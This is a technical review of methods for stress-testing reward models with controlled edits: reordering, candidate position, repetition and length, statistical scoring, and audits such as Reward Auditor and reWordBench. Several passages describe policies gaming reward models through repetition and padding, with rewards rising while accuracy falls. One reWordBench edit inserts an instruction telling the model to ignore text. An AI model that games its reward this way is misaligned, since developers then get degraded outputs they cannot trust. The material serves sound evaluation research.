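In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of the input such reward models use. They tested two process reward models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one that scores whole solutions and one that scores individual steps. Their edits removed the question, the first or second half of the steps, or everything except the final answer. They also replaced the numbers in the question, and paired solutions with questions from other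 problems. They call this last edit "question shuffling", but none of their edits reorders the steps.

The team first measured the absolute change in the score, using 32 solutions per question. Removing the question changed the scores least. Mismatched questions changed them moderately, and new numbers changed them more, especially on school maths problems. The team then used the edited inputs for best-of-n selection, and the table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four maths benchmarks. The Skywork model chose among 16 answers from a 7B maths model, and the Llama models chose among 8 answers from a 1B general model.

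| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Llama, whole solution | Llama, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with a wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

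Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is internally coherent more than whether it solves the problem. Their results strongly support the claim that the models judge coherence, since the Llama models kept 71 and 77 per cent of the gain from selection without the question. However, a solution often restates the quantities in the problem, so a reward model can check much of the reasoning without the question.

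The results with wrong questions, by contrast, suggest that both Llama models do compare the solution with the question. A perfect judge would find that no candidate answered the wrong question, so its choice among them would be arbitrary and the gain would disappear, as it did for both Llama models. The Skywork model kept about half of its gain, but the full gain was only 2.1 points, so the difference could be noise. A large change in score after the edit to the numbers is not clear evidence of a flaw either. The edit usually makes the old solution wrong, so a good reward model should lower the score substantially, but the absolute change does not show whether the score rose or fell.

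A tester who reorders steps needs to track where the final answer ends up. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examined experiments that corrupt parts of a chain of reasoning, and found that a language model was sensitive to corruption wherever the answer text appeared. At 7 billion parameters, corrupting the middle steps had an effect of −0.083, while corrupting the answer text at the end had an effect of −0.595. If a shuffle moves "the answer is 48" into the middle, a lower score may be due to that move rather than the broken logic.

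Keeping the last line in place avoids this. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) did so with stories and dialogues, shuffling only what came before the last utterance. In *CRoS*, a frozen language model computes how likely the original final answer is after the original steps and after the reordered ones. The method uses this comparison as a reward for training a policy, not to test a reward model, but its shuffling procedure would work for such a test.

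### The order of two candidates

When a generative reward model compares two responses, one has to come first in the prompt. Swapping them should never change the winner. Scalar reward models cannot fail this test because they score each response separately.

Some generative models fail this test badly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B picked the better response in 75.8 per cent of pairs from an instruction-following benchmark in one order and 29.6 per cent in another. Its verdict must therefore have changed on at least 46 per cent of pairs, and it was right in both orders on at most 29.6 per cent. On a different benchmark, RM-R1-7B's accuracy was 81.8 per cent in one order and 69.9 per cent in another.

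A difference in accuracy can miss the bias entirely. For pairs of images, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) subtracts accuracy in the reversed order from accuracy in the original order. If a model always picks the first candidate, and the better one comes first in half the pairs, its accuracy is 50 per cent in both orders. The difference is then 0, although the model changes its choice in every pair. *AesRM* (2026) instead measures the percentage of pairs in which the choice changes, which would be 100 per cent here. By that measure, the reward model UniRM changed its preferred video in 29.9 per cent of pairs on one test set and 10.4 per cent on another.

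According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, so a test with obviously unequal pairs will underestimate it. If the reward model samples its explanation, some flips will also be due to chance, because the model may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Running the same order twice shows how often this happens.

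The favoured position differs between models. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the first response 60 per cent of the time, while the project's own generative reward model initially preferred the second. Reinforcement learning moved that model's average towards 50 per cent. This is an improvement, but individual verdicts could still depend on the order even when the two positions win about equally often.

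*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows how this affects which responses language models select when they judge against a rubric. It ranked the candidates for each prompt twice, once with a fixed ordering in the judging prompt and once with balanced orderings. The top candidate changed for 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B had the least bias on average, but its top choice still changed for 21 to 38 per cent of prompts. This is possible because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average and still change individual rankings.

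A developer can run each pairwise comparison in both orders and accept only matching verdicts. This doubles the number of comparisons and leaves no winner when the verdicts differ, which is likely to happen for many of the closest pairs.

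## What does repeated text test?

Repeating part of a response makes it longer without adding information, so the score shouldn't rise. A reward model can fail this test either because it rewards repetition itself or because it scores longer text higher regardless of its content. Developers need to know which, because fixing one fault can leave the other in place.

### Phrases, whole answers and restated points

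A tester can repeat a phrase, repeat the whole answer, or restate a point in new words. The table shows each edit applied to the answer "Boil it for nine minutes, then cool it under the tap."

| Edit | What follows the original answer | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a phrase | "under the tap. under the tap. under the tap." | The score falls |
| Copy the whole answer | "Boil it for nine minutes, then cool it under the tap." | The score falls |
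| Restate the point | "Nine minutes in boiling water is enough, and cold running water will cool it." | The score doesn't rise |

The copied phrase breaks the grammar and looks like a malfunction. Copying the whole answer leaves every sentence intact, but the reader has to read twice as much to learn the same thing. The restated version is harder to fault because it reads well and some readers would welcome it after a long explanation, so the tester can safely require only that the score doesn't rise.

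Some prompts call for repetition. A song repeats its chorus, and a long report may need a closing summary. The tester should leave such prompts out because people may reasonably prefer the repeated version.

A short program can find exact copies by counting repeated word sequences, so a developer could remove them before the reward model scores the text. Counting misses points restated in different words, so the restatement probe reveals more about whether the reward model compares meanings.

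OpenAI's test doubled a title, so the repeated text was a copy of the whole answer. The larger 2020 reward model gave the higher score to the doubled title in about four cases out of ten. The StressTest edit in *reWordBench* also appends repeated text.

### Why a copied phrase can score well

He et al. tested repeated phrases on automatic text metrics, which score a text much as a reward model does. Their test, Rep-k, appends k copies of a text's last four tokens, which should lower the score. In their example, a passage ends in "dissensions that occur." and the test adds more copies of those three words and the full stop.

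The table shows some of their results, where higher scores are better. BARTScore rates a text by the probability that a language model called BART assigns it, and the two translation rows use differently trained versions of BART. BLEURT is a metric trained to predict human ratings. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so the team reversed its sign.

| Metric | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
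|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, translations (trained on news summaries) | −2.168 | −1.889 | −1.721 | −1.652 |
| BARTScore, translations (also trained on paraphrases) | −1.868 | −1.956 | −1.864 | −1.839 |
| BLEURT, translations | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| BARTScore precision, summaries | −2.718 | −2.122 | −1.675 | −1.451 |
| BARTScore recall, summaries | −3.249 | −3.246 | −3.251 | −3.252 |
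| GPT-2 perplexity, encyclopedia text | −21.81 | −15.48 | −10.70 | −8.08 |

In the first row, each increase in repetition raised the score. In the second row, ten copies lowered the score, which counts as a pass, but twenty copies brought it slightly above the original and thirty raised it further. A tester should therefore try several values of k.

BLEURT passed at all three values because its score stayed below 0.716, but it scored thirty copies higher than ten. If a reward model behaved like this, a policy that had already begun to repeat itself would earn a higher reward by continuing. The tester should therefore compare the repeated versions with one another as well as with the original.

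Once the context contains the same phrase several times, a language model can easily predict the next word. When He and colleagues repeated the phrase "hard to miss." at the end of a passage, GPT-2 gave the first copy a slightly higher probability than the original ending, and the probability kept increasing with further copies.

Averaging turns this into a higher score. Suppose a 20-token text has an average log-probability of −2.5 per token, for a total of −50. Ten copies of its last four tokens add 40 tokens, and if these average −0.5 each, the total falls to −70. But the average rises from −2.5 to −70/60, or about −1.17. BARTScore uses the average, so adding tokens that are easy to predict raises the score.

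The precision and recall rows support this explanation. For precision, BART predicts the summary, including the copies, from a reference. For recall, it predicts the reference from the summary, so the copies are only part of its input. Thirty copies raised precision by 1.27 but changed recall by only 0.003.

He et al. found the same weakness when they submitted an entire news article as its own summary. The score from one variant of BARTScore rose from −1.376 to −0.368. When they used the total log-probability instead of the average, the score fell from −82.95 to −166.25, as it should. They don't recommend this as a general fix, because a total favours summaries that are too short.

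A scalar reward model doesn't compute its score from these probabilities. But it usually starts as a language model, so its internal representation may carry information about how predictable the text is, and preference training determines how that affects the score. The preference pairs may teach the model little about scoring repetition, since a fluent language model seldom writes the same phrase thirty times. The results for text metrics are a good reason to run Rep-k on reward models, but they aren't evidence that reward models fail it.

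### Restated lists

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used restated text to test language models prompted to compare answers. They selected 23 answers with a numbered list and asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information. They then put the rephrased list before the original, so an answer with five items became one with ten. A model failed if it judged the longer answer to be better.

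Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, or 91.3 per cent. GPT-4 failed on two, or 8.7 per cent. All three judges declared a tie when they compared two identical answers, so they could recognise equal quality in the simplest case.

The difference between 2 and 21 failures is too large to be due to chance, but 23 answers are too few to measure GPT-4's failure rate precisely. With two failures, the true rate could be from about 1 to 28 per cent. Anyone who repeats the test should also present each pair in both orders, because Zheng and colleagues found in another experiment that Claude-v1 favoured the first of two similar answers 75 per cent of the time.

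These judges are long out of date, but the test design is still useful. Its main limitation is that the edit both restates the list's content and doubles its length. Zheng and colleagues present the design as a test of verbosity bias, a preference for longer responses even when they are no better. But a judge could pass by noticing the duplicated items and still favour long answers that don't repeat themselves.

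*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a tournament in which language models argued for answers in 100, 200 or 300 words and GPT-4-Turbo judged them. Debaters earned higher ratings with longer arguments, and the paper reports that the judge favoured these over shorter, more truthful ones. The arguments differed in content as well as length, so this is weaker evidence of a preference for length than a controlled edit would provide.

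*Judging the Judges* (2026) used two kinds of pairs to separate verbosity from completeness. In the expansion pairs, one response was longer without being better. Three of the five judges preferred the longer response, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude leaned toward the shorter response, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral, at −0.04. In the truncation pairs, only the longer response was complete, and each of the five judges chose it in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

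A judge that always picked the longer response would get every truncation pair right, so only the expansion pairs expose the bias. The results mean that a developer can't assume that every current judge is biased towards length, or apply the same correction to all of them.

### Separating repetition from length

Replacing the repeated passage with an irrelevant one of equal length can show whether repetition or length is responsible for a change in score. For example, a reward model might score an answer 1.0, a version with a repeated passage 1.4, and a version with an irrelevant passage 1.5. The irrelevant passage raises the score by 0.5, slightly more than the 0.4 from repetition, so the model is probably rewarding length.

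The same three versions can produce other patterns. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Original | Repeated passage | Irrelevant passage of equal length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | The model rewards length |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | The model rewards repetition itself |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | The model penalises repetition but rewards other padding |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | The model penalises both, as it should |

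A tester who ran only the repetition probe would miss the third pattern, because the model would pass. In the first pattern, the model still fails the probe, whatever the reason. A policy that repeats a passage gains 0.4, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a predicted 60 per cent chance that people would choose the repeated version. The reason for the failure affects the remedy, because if the developer removed repeated sentences, the reward for length would remain and the policy could fill the space with something else.

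Irrelevant text is an imperfect control, because a good reward model should give a lower score for irrelevance. In the first pattern, length might add 0.8 and irrelevance might subtract 0.3, for the same net gain of 0.5. A fourth version with an equally long passage of new and useful information can help. It should score highest. If it also scores 1.5, the model is probably responding more to the amount of text than to its content.

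There is good evidence that reward models can favour longer responses. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then used it to score 4,000 responses from a language model. Score and length were strongly correlated. The longer responses may have contained more useful material, so the correlation alone doesn't prove a fault. OpenAI's labellers, for example, preferred hand-edited summaries more often when the edit had made them longer.

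Shen and colleagues point out that a reward model that relies on length can still reach almost perfect accuracy on held-out pairs if length also predicts the labels in those pairs. The error becomes visible when a policy starts producing long responses that are no better than shorter ones. A tester can reveal it earlier with a controlled edit that changes an answer's length without improving it.

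To reduce the bias, the team trained two networks together. The main one had 7 billion parameters, and the other had 560 million and received random noise in its input. The noise damages the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact, which encourages the small network to learn the effect of length. The team trained the networks' combined output to predict people's choices, which reduced the pressure on the main network to learn that effect. The team then used only the main network to train the policy.

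The main network's scores were spread more evenly across response lengths than those of an ordinary reward model. This is encouraging but not decisive, because a completely even spread would undervalue the longer responses if they really were better on average. Comparing matched versions of the same answer would be a better check.

Responses also grew longer in more recent training. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies against ordinary reward models that score the whole response. Average response length on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 1,473 to 2,164 characters for the small model Phi-3 mini, and from 1,221 to 2,218 for Llama 3 8B.

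AlpacaEval uses a language model as a judge to compare a policy's responses with those of a reference model. The training raised Phi-3 mini's win rate by 14.7 points, from 14.4 to 29.1 per cent. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses, rose from 18.9 to 27.1 per cent. That gain of 8.2 points is little more than half the unadjusted one.

### Policies that learn to repeat themselves

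A policy will sometimes repeat text by chance, because the language model that training starts from is already likely to do so. Reinforcement learning can then make the repetition more frequent.

The usual safeguard, the β log(π/π₀) penalty for moving away from the starting model, offers little protection against repetition. Suppose the policy becomes certain to produce 40 tokens that each had a probability of 0.9 under the starting model, as might happen several copies into a repeated phrase. With β = 0.01, the value Yin and colleagues used, the total penalty would be 0.04, about a tenth of the 0.4 gained by the repeated passage in the invented example. The first copy would incur a larger penalty than later ones. If the 40 tokens each had a starting probability of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.92.

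Sampling settings can hide a reward model's tendency to reward repetition. Shen and colleagues generated responses during training with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. A policy trained this way repeats itself less often, so it has fewer chances to be rewarded for repetition. The reward model may still have this tendency, and the problem could appear when another developer trains without the penalty.

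#### Rewards for parts of a response

Some methods reward individual parts of a response, so we can check whether a repeated sentence earns rewards each time it appears. Yin and colleagues compared a reward model that scores every token with one that scores short segments. In one response to the question "What causes earthquakes?", a policy repeated a sentence about tectonic plates several times. The token-level model gave high rewards to tokens in the copies, while the segment-level model gave the copies low rewards. This single example shows that the error can happen, but not how often.

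According to Yin and colleagues, single tokens, which may be fragments of words, mean too little for a model to score reliably. Their method may also help because it starts a new segment where the next token is hard to predict. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a copied sentence will probably form one or two long segments and receive one or two rewards instead of a dozen.

The policy is trained to maximise the sum of the segment rewards, so a copied segment with any positive reward, however low, would raise the total. To avoid this, the method subtracts the average reward for segments at that position in a response, which turns a below-average reward into a penalty. Without this step, responses on AlpacaEval grew from 2,257 to 2,446 characters, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 31.1 to 19.6 per cent. The increase in length is consistent with more repetition, though longer responses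 aren't necessarily repetitive.

The same problem can affect process reward models. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and a policy inserts a copy of the first step that also scores 0.9. The effect depends on how the developer combines the scores.

| Combined score | Original three steps | With one copied step |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.40 | 3.30 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
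| Product | 0.486 | 0.437 |

Summing step scores rewards every repeated step, while averaging them rewards repeating only the steps that score above average. Repeating steps can't raise the policy's reward if it is the minimum or the product of the step scores.

In *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025), a model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is wrong if all the earlier steps are right. Multiplying the values of 1 − h(t) gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), which is never above zero, so an extra step can't add to the total directly. It could still raise the total by lowering h(t) for later steps. The method may also favour short solutions, because even a necessary step lowers the total slightly unless the model is certain that the step is right.

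When Zhang and colleagues trained policies with existing process reward models, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell. Training with their own reward model avoided this and worked about as well as training with answers checked against the correct solution. The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the policies were copying steps, since they could have exploited the reward in other ways. Counting repeated steps during training would show whether they were copying.

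#### Repetition under rubric-based rewards

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition in policies trained to write short stories. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, scored 11.51 for repeated word sequences, where lower is better. Training against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score each story, raised this to 13.58. The team's own method lowered it to 7.52.

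Their method differs from the fixed rubric in two ways. The judge compares each story with the policy's other stories for the same prompt instead of giving it a score, and the reward is the share of comparisons the story wins. The rubric also gains a new criterion every 100 training steps, which receives half the total weight, so the policy has less time to exploit any one criterion.

Despite the extra repetition, stories from the policy trained with the fixed rubric beat the starting model's 57.5 per cent of the time on a fiction benchmark. The policy trained with the growing rubric won 73.9 per cent of the time, and in a separate comparison human annotators preferred its stories to the starting model's 70.5 per cent of the time. The repetition figures have no error bars, so the 18 per cent increase under the fixed rubric is less certain than the much larger gap between the two trained policies.

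Motwani and colleagues describe more repetition as a common sign that a policy is exploiting a judge's insensitivity to redundant wording. But training can also make a policy repetitive by narrowing its choice of words. Entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell to 73 per cent of its starting value under the fixed rubric and to 93 per cent under the growing one. A policy with fewer likely continuations may reuse the same phrases even if the judge doesn't reward them.

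A repetition probe on the judge would help decide between these explanations. The tester could take stories from the starting model, copy or restate some of their phrases, and see whether the judge's scores fall. If they don't, nothing in the reward discourages repetition. If they fall clearly, the policy's narrowing is the more likely cause, and the developer should look at the training method before replacing the judge.

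## How should the results be scored?

To score a probe, a tester compares the reward model's scores for original and edited texts with the expected verdict, then works out how much of the result could be chance. There are five steps:

1. Choose base texts that suit the edit, such as summaries of at least three sentences for a shuffle.
2. Apply the edit to each text in the same way.
3. Ask people to confirm the expected verdict before the reward model scores anything.
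4. Score the original and the edited version under the same prompt.
5. Report the pass rate and the average reward margin, each with its uncertainty.

### Checking the edits with people

Edits can change more than the tester intended, especially when a language model writes them. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models on ten kinds of edit and printed an example of each. In the synonym example, the original text describes flæskesteg, a Danish roast, as a "roast beef dish" made from pork belly. The edit calls it roasted pork belly, which removes a factual error. Another edit lengthened a maths answer about a month that starts on a Monday. The original correctly says that the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the longer version says Wednesday. A reward model that changed its judgement after either edit could be right to do so.

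For a directional probe, the tester can show people both versions in random order, without saying which is the original, and ask which is better. For an invariance probe on a preference pair, the tester can ask whether the better response is still better after the edit. Two people should judge each case, and the tester should report how many cases they rejected.

People need to check the test cases for faults before the model runs. A tester who checks only the failures will remove the faulty cases that the model failed and keep the faulty ones it passed, which inflates the pass rate. If a probe is too large to check in full, people can check a random sample of 100 cases, and the tester can publish the share they found to be valid.

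### How many cases?

OpenAI's larger reward model had a pass rate of 58.4 per cent on doubled titles. Suppose that rate came from 200 pairs. The standard error of a pass rate p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 3.5 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 52 to 65 per cent. The model would probably be better than guessing, but its true pass rate could be anywhere from barely above half to nearly two thirds.

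| Number of pairs | 95% interval for a pass rate of 58.4% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 45% to 72% |
| 200 | 52% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 55% to 61% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs. The formula also becomes unreliable when the pass rate is near 100 per cent. For 198 passes out of 200, it gives an upper limit above 100 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 96.4 to 99.7 per cent.

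These figures hold only if the cases are independent. If a tester makes four shuffles of each of 50 answers, the 200 cases are not independent, because a reward model that gets one shuffle of an answer wrong is likely to get the others wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between shuffles of the same answer, the 200 cases carry as much information as 80 independent ones. The interval for 58.4 per cent then runs from 48 to 69, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

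*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem in paraphrased questions by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small, so the correct ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one when an evaluation samples the same item repeatedly.

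Testers comparing two reward models should run both on the same cases and analyse the difference case by case, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for language models. Suppose one model passes 150 of 200 cases and another passes 130. If the results were independent, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 4.6 points. But if the first model passes 30 cases that the second fails, and the second passes 10 that the first fails, the standard error is only 3.1 points, because the cases on which they agree add no noise to the difference.

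### When the pass rate and the reward margin disagree

A pass rate doesn't show how close each decision was. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests reward models on small factual errors, includes an example. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The model passes, but a margin of 0.01 means it predicts little better than even odds that a person would choose the correct sentence. When the wrong sentence had a few more words at the end, it scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

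An edit can also change scores a lot without affecting any ranking. In this invented example, a policy writes four responses to one prompt, and adding headings to response A raises its score by 2.

| Response | Score | Difference from average | Score with headings on A | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.3 | 3.0 | +1.8 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
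| D | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Best-of-4 sampling picks A with or without the headings. But reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores. Many methods make a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. Adding the headings makes the push towards A six times as strong, and training now makes B less likely instead of more likely. A test that counts only changes in ranking would miss both effects.

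Reward models score on different scales, so a tester needs a common unit to compare their margins. One option is to divide each margin by the standard deviation of the same model's margins on ordinary preference pairs. Zang and colleagues instead convert the margin into the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would choose the better response, which they call the model's confidence.

Confidence is easy to interpret, but it hides large changes in the margin when it starts near 100 per cent. If the margin falls from 1 to −1, confidence drops from 73 to 27 per cent, but an equal fall from 6 to 4 lowers it only from 99.8 to 98.2 per cent. If an edit to both responses lowers both scores by 2, neither the margin nor the confidence changes, so the tester should also report how far each score moved.

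### The sign-flip test

Even an edit with no real effect will usually change a model's average confidence across a sample of pairs slightly. The sign-flip test measures how often a fall as large as the observed one would occur by chance. Suppose a tester edits five preference pairs and the model's confidence in the better response falls by 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.05.

If the edit had no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" would be interchangeable within each pair, and each of these differences would be as likely to be a rise as a fall. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. The test calculates the same statistic for each pattern, in this case t, the mean difference divided by its standard error. No other pattern gives a t as large as the observed five falls, because changing even the smallest fall into a rise reduces the mean fall from 0.060 to 0.052. The p-value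 is therefore 1/32, or 0.031.

With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, however large the falls. Reaching 0.01 takes at least seven pairs. With 129 pairs there are far too many patterns to list, so a program draws B of them at random and counts how many, c, have a statistic at least as large as the observed one. Zang and colleagues use p = (c + 1)/(B + 1). Adding 1 to both numbers includes the observed pattern in the count, so p can never be zero.

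The team uses an effect size, the mean fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, because a p-value doesn't measure how large the falls are. In the example, the effect size is 0.06/0.031, or about 1.9, which is high because the falls are similar to one another. Falls that averaged only 0.001 would have an effect size of 5 if their standard deviation was 0.0002, even though they would be too small to matter to developers. The mean fall should therefore be reported beside the effect size.

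Unlike an ordinary t-test, the sign-flip test doesn't require the differences to follow a normal distribution. For nearly every model that Zang and colleagues tested, the differences were not normally distributed under several of the edits. The sign-flip test still requires independent pairs, so if several edits share a base text, the tester should flip the signs of their differences together.

The team also compared both tests with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume normality either. The sign-flip test's p-values correlated with Wilcoxon's at 0.85 or more for every edit, while the t-test's correlation was as low as −0.02. This gap is surprising because a t-test and a sign-flip test based on the same statistic normally give similar results on more than a hundred pairs. A mismatch in the setup could produce it, such as comparing a two-sided t-test with one-sided versions of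 the other two.

### Running many probes

A threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm in one test out of 20 when the edit has no effect. If a tester runs ten independent probes on a reward model that has none of the faults, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. Ten probes on each of 26 such models would produce about 13 false alarms.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results a tester reports as significant. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/L, where L is the number of tests. The tester then finds the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit and reports the results with the k smallest p-values as significant.

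Suppose ten probes give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.045, and five above 0.05. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The first three results are significant. The fourth and fifth are not, although both are below 0.05.

*Reward Auditor* adjusts these limits for groups of edits by dividing each limit by a weight, the estimated probability that the edit has no effect. If the fourth probe above belonged to a group with a weight of 0.5, its limit would double to 0.040 and its result would be significant. This makes real effects easier to detect in groups where they are common. But the method's proof guarantees little when there are few tests. For ten tests, its upper bound on the false discovery rate is at least 39 per cent, though the actual rate may be much lower.

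### An audit of 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues applied these methods to data from *RM-Bench*. For the benchmark's chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct answers and then insert factual errors into copies of them. Human annotators checked that each original was correct and that each copy contained the error. The audit used 129 of these pairs. Five of the audit's ten edits changed the prompt, and the other five changed both responses.

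The table shows the number of models whose confidence fell significantly under each edit, based on the significance marks in the February 2026 revision. It also gives the median effect size across all 26 models.

| Edit | Text edited | Models with a significant fall | Median effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | Prompt | 2 | 0.05 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 | 0.02 |
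| Random username at the end | Prompt | 12 | 0.16 |
| Random web link at the end | Prompt | 13 | 0.20 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 | 0.16 |
| Synonyms | Responses | 20 | 0.29 |
| Longer version | Responses | 4 | 0.00 |
| Markdown formatting | Responses | 9 | 0.08 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 | 0.45 |
| Translation with added detail and formatting | Responses | 11 | 0.14 |

Synonyms and translation had the largest negative effects. The random username and web link had smaller effects, but these are easier to interpret because neither addition changes what the user is asking. About half the models were less confident in the correct answer when a username or link followed the question.

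The test detects only drops in a model's confidence, so the table leaves out edits that raised it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident when the responses were longer (an effect size of −0.38) or had Markdown formatting (−0.49). A developer who wants a reward model to ignore presentation should check for changes in both directions.

The first version of the paper and the revision both report that 80.7 per cent of models, or 21 of 26, failed at least one edit. But the revision's results table has significance marks for 22 models, or 84.6 per cent. The extra model may be Qwen3-8B. One of its marks is for synonyms, where an effect size of 0.109 with 129 pairs gives a p-value of about 0.11. Recalculating the p-values from the printed effect sizes and applying the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg correction leaves 21 models with significant falls, and Qwen3-8B is not among them. This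 matches the figure in the text, though it could be a coincidence.

Accuracy and confidence sometimes diverged widely in the audit. Translation had its largest effect, 0.741, on Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, but the model ranked the same number of pairs correctly before and after. Quotation marks in the prompt, by contrast, changed SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct's accuracy by 51 points with an effect size of only 0.047. This is possible if many small changes in one direction crossed the 50 per cent line and larger changes in the other direction didn't, but such an extreme result needs checking. In a separate experiment with trained policies, the falls in confidence predicted the policies' performance better than the changes in accuracy did.

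### Should translation leave the verdict unchanged?

The paper describes the edits to responses as changes of form that leave the "semantic core" intact, but later says that synonyms and translation alter that core.

A faithful translation should leave the ranking unchanged, because a correct answer in Chinese is still better than an incorrect one. Confidence, however, should arguably fall towards 50 per cent, since it is a prediction of what people would choose. The audit translates only the responses, so in the paper's example a person who asked in English would receive two answers in Chinese, and someone who can't read Chinese would have to guess between them. Translating the prompt as well would make the test fairer, with bilingual readers to confirm that the incorrect answer still contains its error.

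Synonyms raise a different problem. *RM-Bench* pairs can differ by a single word, as the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat do, so an edit that replaces or corrects that word can remove the difference the reward model is supposed to detect. If the flæskesteg description was the incorrect answer in its pair, the edit removed the difference between the two answers, and the model's confidence should have dropped. The paper reports no human check of the edited pairs, so it is unclear how often this happened.

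The same two edits did much less harm outside chat. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 4 models on coding problems and 5 on maths problems, while synonyms did so for 1 and 3 models respectively. *RM-Bench* has 228 coding pairs and 529 maths pairs, so small samples can't explain this. Changing the wording or language leaves code and equations largely intact, so it probably also preserves the difference between the two responses.

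A fall on the translation or synonym edits is therefore weak evidence of a fault until people have confirmed the edited pairs. Excluding the synonyms and both kinds of translation, 18 of the 26 models still show a significant fall on at least one other edit.

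## How do newer reward models fare on larger sets of controlled edits?

Leading reward models often change which of two responses they rank higher after an edit that shouldn't affect which is better. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased chat and safety prompts and their responses in the reWordBench suite, the average accuracy of ten models fell from 87 to 75 per cent. Rewording affects process reward models much less, but their scores also fall surprisingly little when a solution is paired with a different question.

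### Twenty-eight edits to one benchmark

RewardBench is a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. By the end of 2024, the best reward models ranked at least 95 per cent of its pairs correctly. Wu and colleagues suspected that some of this accuracy came from overfitting to the benchmark, so they edited the pairs and measured accuracy again. Nine of their edits insert text into a template, ten imitate natural noise such as typing errors or faulty speech recognition, and nine apply only to Python code, maths or safety.

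The paper tests seven scalar models and three generative ones, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard on 2 December 2024. The conference version adds GPT-4o. The table shows the original ten models' average accuracy on a selection of edits, calculated from the paper's results for each model. The starting accuracies differ because some edits apply only to part of the benchmark.

| Family | Edit | Before | After |
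|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Template | Empty phrases after the prompt and responses (StressTest) | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| Template | The better response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 88.3% | 71.0% |
| Natural noise | One word missing from the prompt and from each response | 87.3% | 85.4% |
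| Natural noise | Paraphrase of the prompt and responses | 87.3% | 75.2% |
| Natural noise | Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 87.3% | 56.9% |
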